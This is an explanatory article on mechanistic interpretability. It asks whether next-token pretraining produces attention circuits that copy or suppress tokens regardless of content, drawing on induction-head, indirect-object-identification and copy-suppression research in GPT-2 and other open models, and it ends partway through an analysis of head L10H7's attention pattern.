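# Does next-token pretraining alone produce circuits that move or suppress tokens regardless of content?

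## What does it mean for a circuit to ignore content?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019). Training starts with self-supervised pretraining, in which developers feed the model raw text and the only signal is the token that actually came next. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may follow. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that tries to recover the computation models learn.

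Some of the circuits researchers have found look like rules with blanks that different tokens can fill. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", certain components of a model raise the probability of "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate what it calls induction heads. Other components do the opposite. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, predict a second "love". A component near the end of the network lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calls this operation copy suppression.

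Neither description depends on cats or on love, and it seems that any token could fill the blank. The question is whether next-token training alone produces components that work this way, or whether it produces many separate habits about particular tokens that look like a single rule unless examined closely.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, such a model gets the probability of a whole text by multiplying next-token probabilities: that of the first token, that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training adjusts the weights so that the training text gets as high a probability as possible, which amounts to maximising

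$$\sum_{k}\log P(w_k\mid w_{<k}),$$

where $w_k$ is the token at place $k$ and $w_{<k}$ is everything before it. Copying and repetition appear nowhere in this objective.

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position of the text. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back in. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because components only add to the stream, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component's direct contribution. Researchers can therefore describe what a single component does to the score of "love".

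The components of interest are attention heads. A head at position $i$ looks at the vectors $x_j$ at its own and earlier positions, gives each a weight $a_{ij}$, and writes

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

into the stream. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the head's QK circuit, which compares the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the two are separable: where a head looks and what it then writes are different functions, and one can study each alone.

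They also show how to read the OV circuit in terms of tokens. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The entry in row "love", column "war" is the amount by which attending to "love" changes the logit of "war". The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have a positive diagonal and a suppressing head a negative one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

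Weights show what a head would do if it attended to a given token. To test whether that matters to the model's predictions, researchers commonly use two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zero or an average, and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its counterpart from another input. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, do this in three runs on prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They record a clean run, then a corrupted run in which a fresh letter replaces the second B, then the corrupted run again with one activation restored from the clean run. If the preference for C over B returns, the restored activation carried the information. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) keeps the prompt unchanged and replaces only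 what a head reads at a name's first mention, to test whether the head's output depends on which name is substituted or only on some name having occurred twice.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour. Kim and Valentino's test for a circuit requires that ablating it damages the behaviour, and that ablating the other heads while keeping the circuit preserves the behaviour. Researchers can repeat any of these measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

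### An exact definition

Let $p$ be a permutation of the vocabulary: a relabelling that sends every token to some token, never two to the same one. Write $p(x)$ for the input $x$ with every token relabelled. A component $f$ that takes in tokens and gives out a score for each vocabulary token is content-independent if

$$f(p(x)) = p(f(x))$$

for every input and every permutation. Relabelling first and running the component second gives the same result as the reverse order. Suppose $p$ sends "cat" to "Adobe" and "sat" to "Beijing". A head that raised "sat" by some amount after "cat sat … cat" must raise "Beijing" by exactly that amount after "Adobe Beijing … Adobe", and the rest of its output must change only in its labels. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, put the same idea as a pair of strings: one mechanism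 solves both $ab\dots a\to b$ and $uv\dots u\to v$.

The weights must stay fixed throughout. A similar statement that lets the weights change is true of every transformer, so it gives no information about any particular one. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) states as a lemma that if you relabel the tokens and reorder the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices to match, all the probabilities carry over. This holds because the numbering of the vocabulary is arbitrary. An untrained network has this symmetry, and so does a network that has memorised specific data.

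A whole language model that met the definition would have to give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because the second is the first with its letters relabelled. Its weights could not store the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) built such models by giving each token a fresh random vector in every training sequence. With a vocabulary of about 130 characters, the loss in performance was moderate. After 511 characters of context, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of average uncertainty, lower being better) of 3.38, against 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed far more slowly as the context grew. Ordinary models rely on token-specific knowledge, so content independence is only worth looking for in single heads and circuits.

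Musat and Pimentel's framework also allows a weaker definition, which considers only permutations that map memorised pairs to memorised pairs. These pairs are the associations that a task requires a model to have memorised. Such a permutation can swap "Barack" and "Obama" with another memorised pair, but it cannot separate them. A component that passes the test only for these permutations ignores which names appear but still depends on how they are paired. Much of a trained model could plausibly behave this way. The stricter definition, which allows every permutation, is the one that matches "regardless of content".

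### Matching tokens without favouring any

An induction head reads content, since it has to find the earlier "cat" when the current token is "cat". But it uses only the fact that the two tokens are the same, which stays true when they are relabelled. If the QK circuit gives one high score to every pair of identical tokens and one low score to every other pair, relabelling both tokens in a pair doesn't change its score. The head is therefore content-independent under the definition, even though its output depends on the tokens.

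Elhage and Nanda's group found content-dependent patterns in transformers with a single attention layer. One head raised the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". These scores are tied to particular words, so the pattern disappears if "keep" is relabeled as "Adobe". Most heads in these models were copying heads, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. However, their QK circuits made them attend only to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. The OV circuit, which determines what a head writes, was therefore close to general, while the QK circuit, which determines where it looks, was specific to certain pairs of tokens. Testing the OV circuit alone would have missed this, which is a reason to be wary of the phrase "content-independent head" when only one of the head's two circuits has been measured.

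### A four-token example

Shrink the vocabulary to four tokens, "love", "war", "Adobe" and "Beijing", in that order, and consider two suppressing heads with these OV tables (rows are the token attended to, columns the logit affected):

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0&0&0\\0&-2&0&0\\0&0&-2&0\\0&0&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}-8&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $p$ swap "love" and "war". Head $M$ attends to "love" and lowers it by 2. After the swap, it attends to "war" and lowers it by 2, as the definition requires. Head $N$ lowers "love" by 8, so the definition requires it to lower "war" by 8 after the swap, but it has no effect.

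On a prompt about love and war, the two heads would differ only in strength. Both diagonals sum to −8 and neither matrix has a positive eigenvalue, so these summary statistics don't distinguish the heads either. Telling them apart requires comparing the diagonals entry by entry.

The tables that pass for every permutation are those whose diagonal entries are all equal and whose off-diagonal entries are all equal, so they have the form $\lambda I+\gamma\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) proves this, though the lemma is better known from *Deep Sets* (2017). Swapping two tokens exchanges their diagonal entries, so a table that the swap leaves unchanged must have the same number in both places. A series of swaps can move any off-diagonal entry to the position of any other, so those entries must be equal too.

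The $\gamma$ term adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so only $\lambda$ matters. The head copies the attended token if $\lambda$ is positive, suppresses it if $\lambda$ is negative, and has no effect if $\lambda$ is zero. Copying and suppression are therefore the only content-independent operations for a head that responds linearly to one attended token.

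No real head can perform either of them exactly. A head's OV circuit passes everything through a space of often 64 or 128 dimensions, so the rank of its table can't exceed that number. The table $\lambda I$ for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000. A head can only approximate it, with diagonal entries that stand out from their rows and other entries that aren't all zero. When researchers call a trained head content-independent, they mean that it ignores content to some degree, and that degree depends on what they measured.

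### Coverage, reach and evenness

Published results support at least three different readings of "works for any token", and they are easy to run together.

Coverage is the share of the vocabulary for which the rule holds. McDougall and Conmy's team checked the suppressing head in GPT-2 Small token by token, and for 84.70% of the vocabulary the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. Kim's group report the same kind of evidence, a clear negative diagonal, for a head in GPT-2 Medium, but only over the 26 capital letters, a far smaller and more uniform sample. Averages can hide tokens that break the rule. Elhage and colleagues measure copying by whether the eigenvalues of the OV table are positive, and they warn that this establishes only "copying on average". For example, a two-token table with rows (4, −5) and (1, −1) has two positive eigenvalues, about 2.6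 and 0.4, yet attending to the second token lowers its own logit.

Reach is whether the rule holds on inputs unlike the training text. The standard test uses a repeated string of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues include this test in their definition of an induction head. On such a string, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on random strings, so passing is good evidence of generality. But the random tokens still come from the vocabulary the model trained on. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logic problems and held 100 tokens out of the training data entirely. The models struggled when several of the held-out tokens served as variable names. During training, the unembedding vectors of these tokens had collapsed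 to nearly the same vector, so the model had little to distinguish them by in its output. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, also shrinks the differences between these vectors, and tokens that never occur provide no data to separate them again. The same collapse occurred among the 99 reserved, unused tokens of Google's Gemma 3 models. A fully general copying head can still fail on such tokens because their unembedding vectors are nearly identical.

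Evenness is whether the rule holds with equal strength for every token. If the four-token head has −5, −3, −1 and −0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each row suppresses its own token most, so coverage is complete, yet "love" is suppressed 25 times as strongly as "Beijing". The exact definition requires evenness, but most published coverage figures rely on rankings, which cannot detect this unevenness.

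A head can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it can get a good average score on random strings because its effect is very strong for a few tokens, even though it is weak for most of the vocabulary.

### Four claims in one question

"Does pretraining alone produce content-independent circuits?" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of the rest.

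1. The structure exists. Weight tables, ablation and patching on a finished model can establish this.
2. It is there after pretraining only. This takes the same measurements on a base model or on checkpoints from pretraining. For GPT-2 the point comes free, since GPT-2 is a base model. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of up to 12 billion parameters (GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo), so for much larger systems the claim is an extrapolation.
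3. Training made it, and the architecture did not. This takes a comparison with untrained weights. In Elhage and Nanda's models, the OV tables of randomly initialised heads had a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues, whereas after training 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying.
4. The general tendency of text to repeat itself drove the learning, and regularities of particular tokens did not. Only experiments that change the training text can show this.

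Comparing a network before and after training makes the claim about architecture look easier to settle than it is. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that if a simplified transformer starts with weights that don't change when the tokens are relabelled, such as all zeros, an idealised form of training preserves that property. The proof also requires that relabelling leave the training loss unchanged, which is not true of natural text. Still, it shows that a network can end up treating all tokens alike partly because it started out that way.

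Theory offers some guidance on which features of the training text drive these circuits to form. Musat and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of tasks and models, that statistics of the training data govern the competition between reading an answer from the context and recalling it from memorised associations. Less is known about what drives suppression. McDougall and Conmy give an unusually complete account of what one suppression head does, but say they do not know why language models form such heads.

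### One shared rule or many separate associations

People often pose the underlying dispute as "learned structure or data statistics", two categories that overlap. Kim and colleagues describe a version of it in the debate over reasoning, where one side sees systematic rules and the other sees superficial patterns picked up in training. Everything a model learns in pretraining comes from its data, and the fact that a phrase which has occurred once is likely to occur again is itself a statistic of text, as measurable as the frequency of "the". A fully general copying head would therefore be both learned structure and a product of data statistics.

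Olsson and Elhage draw a better distinction, based on the form of what is learned, when they say that induction heads do not memorise a fixed table of which tokens follow which. A circuit could learn a single shared rule, with one $\lambda$ for every row of the table, or many separate token-level associations, each acquired from its own occurrences in the text. If "Adobe Beijing" never occurred in training, the shared rule would still make "Beijing" more likely after "Adobe Beijing … Adobe", but the separate associations would not, because they have no entry for that pair.

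Real heads probably lie between the two, because a narrow OV circuit has to share some weights between tokens. In GPT-2 Small, about 98,000 weights determine a table of 2.5 billion entries. Even heads that store particular phrases share weights, and this sometimes causes errors. Elhage and colleagues note that a head which raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay". In slightly larger models they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense, which apply to whole groups of words. A broad negative diagonal could therefore come from one rule, or from a few hundred groups of similar tokens, each with its own strength.

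## How do attention heads move a token, whichever token it is?

Researchers understand induction heads better than any other copying component, and can trace how they work in the weights of small models. An induction head completes "A B … A" with B. It needs an earlier head to record that A came just before B, because nothing else about B links it to the current token, A.

### Two heads in sequence

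Take "Adobe Beijing … Adobe". Olsson and colleagues describe a mechanism that comes down to four steps:

1. At "Beijing", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and writes the identity of "Adobe" into the residual stream.
2. When "Adobe" comes up again, an induction head in a later layer compares it with the trace that the previous-token head left at each earlier position.
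3. The trace at "Beijing" matches, so the induction head attends there.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, which raises the logit of "Beijing".

The later head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. The previous-token head's output enters through the keys, so researchers call the arrangement K-composition. Suppose the current token is $c$ and an earlier position holds $b$, with $a$ just before it. Leaving out scaling, normalisation and positional information, the attention score for that position is

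$$s(c;a,b)=e_c W_{QK}\,e_b^{\top}+e_c W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}})^{\top}e_a^{\top},$$

where $e_x$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the previous-token head. The left-hand term depends on whether $b$ goes well with $c$. The right-hand term compares $c$ with $a$.

In a content-independent induction head, the left-hand term must be about the same for all pairs, and the right-hand term must take one high value whenever $a$ and $c$ are the same token and one low value whenever they differ. The right-hand term therefore has the form $\lambda I+\gamma\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ again, but here it affects where the head attends. In the small attention-only models that Anthropic's researchers analyzed, this matching term had positive eigenvalues in every induction head. As with OV tables, positive eigenvalues establish matching only on average.

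The equation also shows why the mechanism needs two layers. In a one-layer model no earlier head has written anything, so only the left-hand term exists. The head can attend to "sat" from "cat" because its weights favour that pair, but it cannot detect that "cat" came before "sat" in this particular text.

Olsson's group tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head one trainable number $\alpha$ and mixed every key with the key before it:

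$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. This hands the head the previous token's identity for free. Ordinary one-layer models show little in-context learning, which here means that tokens late in a text become easier to predict than early ones. With the mixed keys, one-layer models developed it.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing the same job. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This method works with positions and uses token identity only to find the earlier copy.

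Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of a real head's behaviour the idealised rule accounts for and reported the results in a comment published with the Olsson paper. Redwood trained two-layer attention-only models, replaced the heads' attention scores with hand-written ones, and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact "A B … A" matches, and otherwise to the first token of the text, recovered about 65%. Allowing the rule to match two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10%. Roughly three quarters of what the induction head's attention contributes therefore comes from checking whether tokens are identical. The rest could be longer matches or sensitivity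 to particular tokens. The experiment did not change the OV circuit, which Scherlis notes copied tokens with some blurring between words of similar meaning.

Induction heads also apply the rule when it makes predictions worse, which is some evidence that they are following a rule. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson's group found that a model became worse at predicting this first "Potter" once its induction heads had formed, because it now predicted another "Dursley".

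### Why the test uses random tokens

Induction heads are defined by their behaviour on a repeated random string, which rules out the possibility that a head is relying on learned associations between words. In ordinary text such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a plain copying head could also attend to "sat", just because its weights favour words that plausibly follow "cat". Olsson and colleagues' test has two parts, prefix matching (attending to the token B that followed the current token A last time) and copying (raising B's logit). They add that the heads "largely decouple" A from B, although some may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

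Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, write the prefix-matching score as

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}A\,[x'_n,\,r_1].$$

Feucht's group use a prompt made of random tokens $x_1 \dots x_n$, a random span $r$ beginning with $r_1$, a line break, and then $x_1 \dots x_n$ again. The last token, $x'_n$, repeats $x_n$, and $r_1$ is the token that followed $x_n$ the first time. $A$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to $r_1$ from $x'_n$, and the score is the average of $A$ over many random spans. A head that always puts all its attention on $r_1$ scores 1. They also weight attention by the length of the vector the head would read, because inactive heads often attend to an unimportant token at the start of the prompt.

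Small open models score close to the maximum. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured eight of them: three from the GPT-2 family, two from Meta's OPT series and three from EleutherAI's Pythia series. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978. Chance was about 0.011, the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over about 90 positions.

A high score shows where a head attends, but the model might still copy well without that head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore set the output of each model's top head to zero and measured the change in a score for copying synthetic sequences. For comparison, he did the same for 24 randomly chosen heads. He also tried removing the MLP block in the top head's layer, which is the feed-forward network that processes each position separately after the heads move information between positions. In the table, a positive change means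 worse copying, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the top head's effect exceeded the mean effect of the random heads.

| Model | Prefix-matching score | Change without top head | Change without MLP block | $z$ for top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
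| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The effect stands out from the random heads only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. All three reach $p = 0.04$, the lowest value possible with 24 random heads, but the effect in Pythia-410M is tiny. Removing Pythia-70M's top head does a lot of damage, but so does removing other heads from such a small model. In the GPT-2 family the effect can't be told apart from noise, and GPT-2 Small copied slightly better without its top induction head.

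Removing the MLP block did more damage than removing the head in five of the eight models, the same five in which the head's effect was unclear. The MLP block works on one position at a time, so it can't itself carry a token from one position to another. But the heads read from and write to a stream that MLP blocks also shape, so the two-head account leaves out something that copying depends on. Saldaña Ulloa accordingly claims only that induction circuits have a causal role.

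Removing a model's top head never lowered its copying score by more than about an eighth, most likely because several heads do the same job. Setting a head's output to zero may also add noise, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output. Some researchers substitute that average for this reason.

In Pythia-160M, removing the top induction head left the model's sensitivity to the difference between real words and impossible letter strings unchanged, at 101% of its original size, so whatever the model has learned about English spelling isn't stored in that head.

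### Moving names in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied copying in a natural task, whereas random strings show what heads can do in isolation. In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and then says that John gives a drink to somebody. The correct completion is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This measure is generous because it compares only the two names, and the sentences follow a regular pattern. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on a separate set of IOI prompts.

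Wang's group traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

- Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has been repeated.
- Previous-token heads and induction heads reach the same result by the route described above.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
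- Name mover heads, at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The two other classes are backup name movers, which matter when the main ones are missing, and negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The three main name movers are late in the network. On average they give 0.59 of their attention to the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To find out whether they would do this for any name, Wang's group tested the heads' OV circuits on their own. They took the model's internal vector for a name after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, as if the head were attending only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. For each of the three heads, it was in more than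 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

This is good evidence that the heads work across one category of token, though a ranking can't show whether they work equally strongly for each token. The test also measures only what the heads write. Where they attend may well depend on content, because the circuit has to pick out names from the other words in the sentence.

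Another experiment in the same study comes closer to the relabelling test. Wang's group replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs recorded on other sentences. When the replacement carried different information about where "John" first appeared, the drop in performance was at least 88% as large as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. When the position was right but the repeated name was different, the drop was less than 8% as large. It hardly matters, for this part of the circuit, which name is repeated. The heads pass along a pointer to a place in the sentence, so these induction heads have a use other than raising the logit of the next token.

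GPT-2 Small's errors fit this account. When an extra sentence about Mary's day made "Mary" occur twice as well, repetition no longer distinguished the names, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

Backup heads offer a parallel to the weak ablation results in the GPT-2 family. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of the eight backups they examined, four behaved much like name movers even before the removal. Among the other four, which varied more, two copied both names equally and one appeared to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups may result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

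The 26 heads alone recover 87% of the full model's performance. But a search found combinations of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model diverge badly, so the description is incomplete. A preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium also found heads that influence the answer without attending to either name, so the layout may not carry over unchanged even to the next model size.

### Copying tokens and copying words

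Larger models can also copy in a way that depends on meaning. Feucht and colleagues studied four base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B). They used the fact that many words consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". An induction head that works token by token promotes "w", then "ax", then "wing". A head that copies the whole word should promote "ax" before the model has written "w".

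They searched for token copiers and concept copiers with activation patching. They recorded each head's output on a prompt whose second half repeated the first, and inserted it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. A head scored as a token copier if this raised the probability of the next random token, and as a concept copier if it raised the probability of the second token of an upcoming multi-token name or phrase. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and the scores were uncorrelated. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", its token copiers attended to "window", the next token, while its concept copiers attended to "ane", the word's last token.

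Concept copiers need the tokens to form a unit that the model has learned, and don't simply copy several arbitrary tokens at once. When Feucht's group repeated the test with random tokens in place of real names, the largest effect on the second token was at least three times smaller in every model.

Removing each group of heads had different consequences. The models read a list of ten items and then had to continue a matching second list, which repeated the items, translated them or gave synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B:

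- Without the top token copiers, copying of random tokens failed, while translation and the other tasks based on meaning survived.
- Without the top concept copiers, translation, synonyms and antonyms suffered, while copying of random tokens survived.
- Copying of ordinary English words survived either removal.

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. Removing the token copiers gave a less clear-cut result in Pythia-6.9B. The separation weakened but did not disappear when all the words were single tokens, so word length explains part of it.

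Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads. When its top 32 token-copying heads were removed, it paraphrased a passage it was asked to repeat. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped a phrase about pleasure, but kept the sense. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B was asked to repeat a short Python loop and wrote a one-line list comprehension instead.

Whether copying ignores content depends on the route. The concept route fails the relabelling test because if "w", "ax" and "wing" become three unrelated tokens, there is no word left to copy. The token route comes much closer to passing, because it handles random tokens, which the model can't copy without it. Either route is enough for ordinary English, so we can't tell which one a model used from the fact that it repeated a sentence correctly.

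### What a high score leaves open

Passing the random-token test proves that a head can copy without relying on meaning, but not that it ignores meaning when there is some. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model with a prefix-matching score of 0.94, higher than the 0.75 of a head that did literal copying. On lists of labelled word pairs such as "March fish: 0", the same head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, such as other pairs of a month and an animal. Given "March snake", for example, it would attend to "April frog". This pattern disappears when those words are relabelled.

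Olsson et al. suggest that such heads may match similar contexts, with exact repetition as a special case. In a random string, the only similar contexts are exact repeats, so a test on random strings can't distinguish these heads from heads that match only exact repeats.

Another head in that model attended to the right token on random strings but did little to raise that token's logit. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and it helped to translate between English, French and German. This head also makes the large model easier to reconcile with Feucht's separate groups of heads, because it counts as an induction head by its attention but would probably rank low as a token copier.

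The score is an average over random tokens, so it depends on how those tokens are chosen. Feucht's group draw theirs by shuffling real documents, to avoid tokens that the model has barely trained on. This is sensible for finding heads, but it means common tokens dominate the score. A score of 0.978 could mean that the head puts 97.8% of its attention on the right place for every token, or that it puts all of its attention there in 97.8% of cases and none in the rest. If the tokens were sampled evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, those failures would cover 1,100 tokens. They could cover far more of the vocabulary when the tokens come from real text, since most tokens are rare, and copying accuracy does fall on rare tokens.

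This evidence also doesn't cover long texts. A chance level of 0.011 implies strings of about a hundred tokens, and the IOI sentences are even shorter. In texts this short, the current token has few earlier exact matches. In a text of thousands of tokens, it may have occurred dozens of times, followed by different tokens, in which case a rule that matches only one preceding token doesn't determine a single answer.

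The evidence on names covers only names that are a single token in GPT-2's tokeniser, in sentences built from 15 templates. The model would have to produce a name split into several tokens either piece by piece or through something like the concept route, and a name mover's copy score can't show which.

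## How do attention heads suppress a token, whichever token it is?

Two of the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit work against the right answer. When the sentence should end with "Mary", they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's choice. Wang and colleagues, who called these heads negative name movers, flipped the sign of each head's OV matrix and repeated the test they had used on the ordinary name movers. The attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The test covered only names, so the heads might suppress only names.

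McDougall and colleagues studied one of the two on ordinary web text. They call it L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and it sits in the second-to-last layer. Its main job, they argue, is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. L10H7 writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the token's logit.

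For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe". L10H7 lowers the probability of "Adobe", which leaves more for the actual next word, "passwords".

To find where the head matters most, the researchers replaced its output with its average and looked for the predictions that got worse. They used OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. The 5% of predictions that the head affected most accounted for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions, one for each step: a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, the head gave that token its highest or second-highest attention, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The researchers read the predictions at the head's input with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual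 stream partway through the network by the unembedding matrix, as if the network ended there.

### What the head writes

Samples of text can't cover a whole vocabulary, but weights can. McDougall's group computed

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ the first feed-forward block, $W_{OV}$ the head's OV matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. This is the OV table of the earlier sections with two changes. Columns now stand for the token attended to and rows for the logit affected, and the tokens pass through the first MLP block before the head reads them. In GPT-2 Small, later layers seem to get a token's identity from that block more than from the raw embedding. Deleting the raw embedding from the stream just after the block even lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

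If L10H7 suppresses whatever token it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in each column. It is among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the most negative 5% for 98.86%. By chance, it would be among the ten most negative for only about 0.02% of tokens.

The calculation assumes that each position holds information about a single token. By layer 10 a position has also picked up information about surrounding tokens, so McDougall and colleagues checked the result on real text. In 78.24% of the cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most.

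The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the" and "in". The head also suppresses words related to the attended token. In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but another token was suppressed more, and nine times out of ten the most suppressed token was a related word. For instance, after attending to "prisons", the head lowered "prison" most, and after "Wrap" it lowered "wrapping" most. Related tokens have similar vectors, but the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, so similarity explains only part of the effect.

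This table fails the relabelling test, which requires all off-diagonal entries to be equal. It has large negative entries for related words, and these would be in the wrong places if "prison" and "Beijing" swapped labels. McDougall's team suggest calling the operation semantic copy suppression. The head's suppression rule is therefore close to general in its coverage, but it acts on small groups of related words as well as on single tokens.

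### Where the head looks

An induction head compares the current token with earlier ones. L10H7 should instead compare earlier tokens with the model's prediction, which is harder to see because the prediction is not a token in the text. When earlier layers predict "love", they write a vector that points in the direction of love's unembedding. The researchers therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and computed

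$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each row now represents a predicted token, and each column represents an earlier token the head could attend to. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary, compared with 0.002% expected by chance.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the input and to unembed them at the output, so "the model predicts love" and "the current token is love" start out as nearly the same vector. A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token might therefore do well on this test without responding to predictions.

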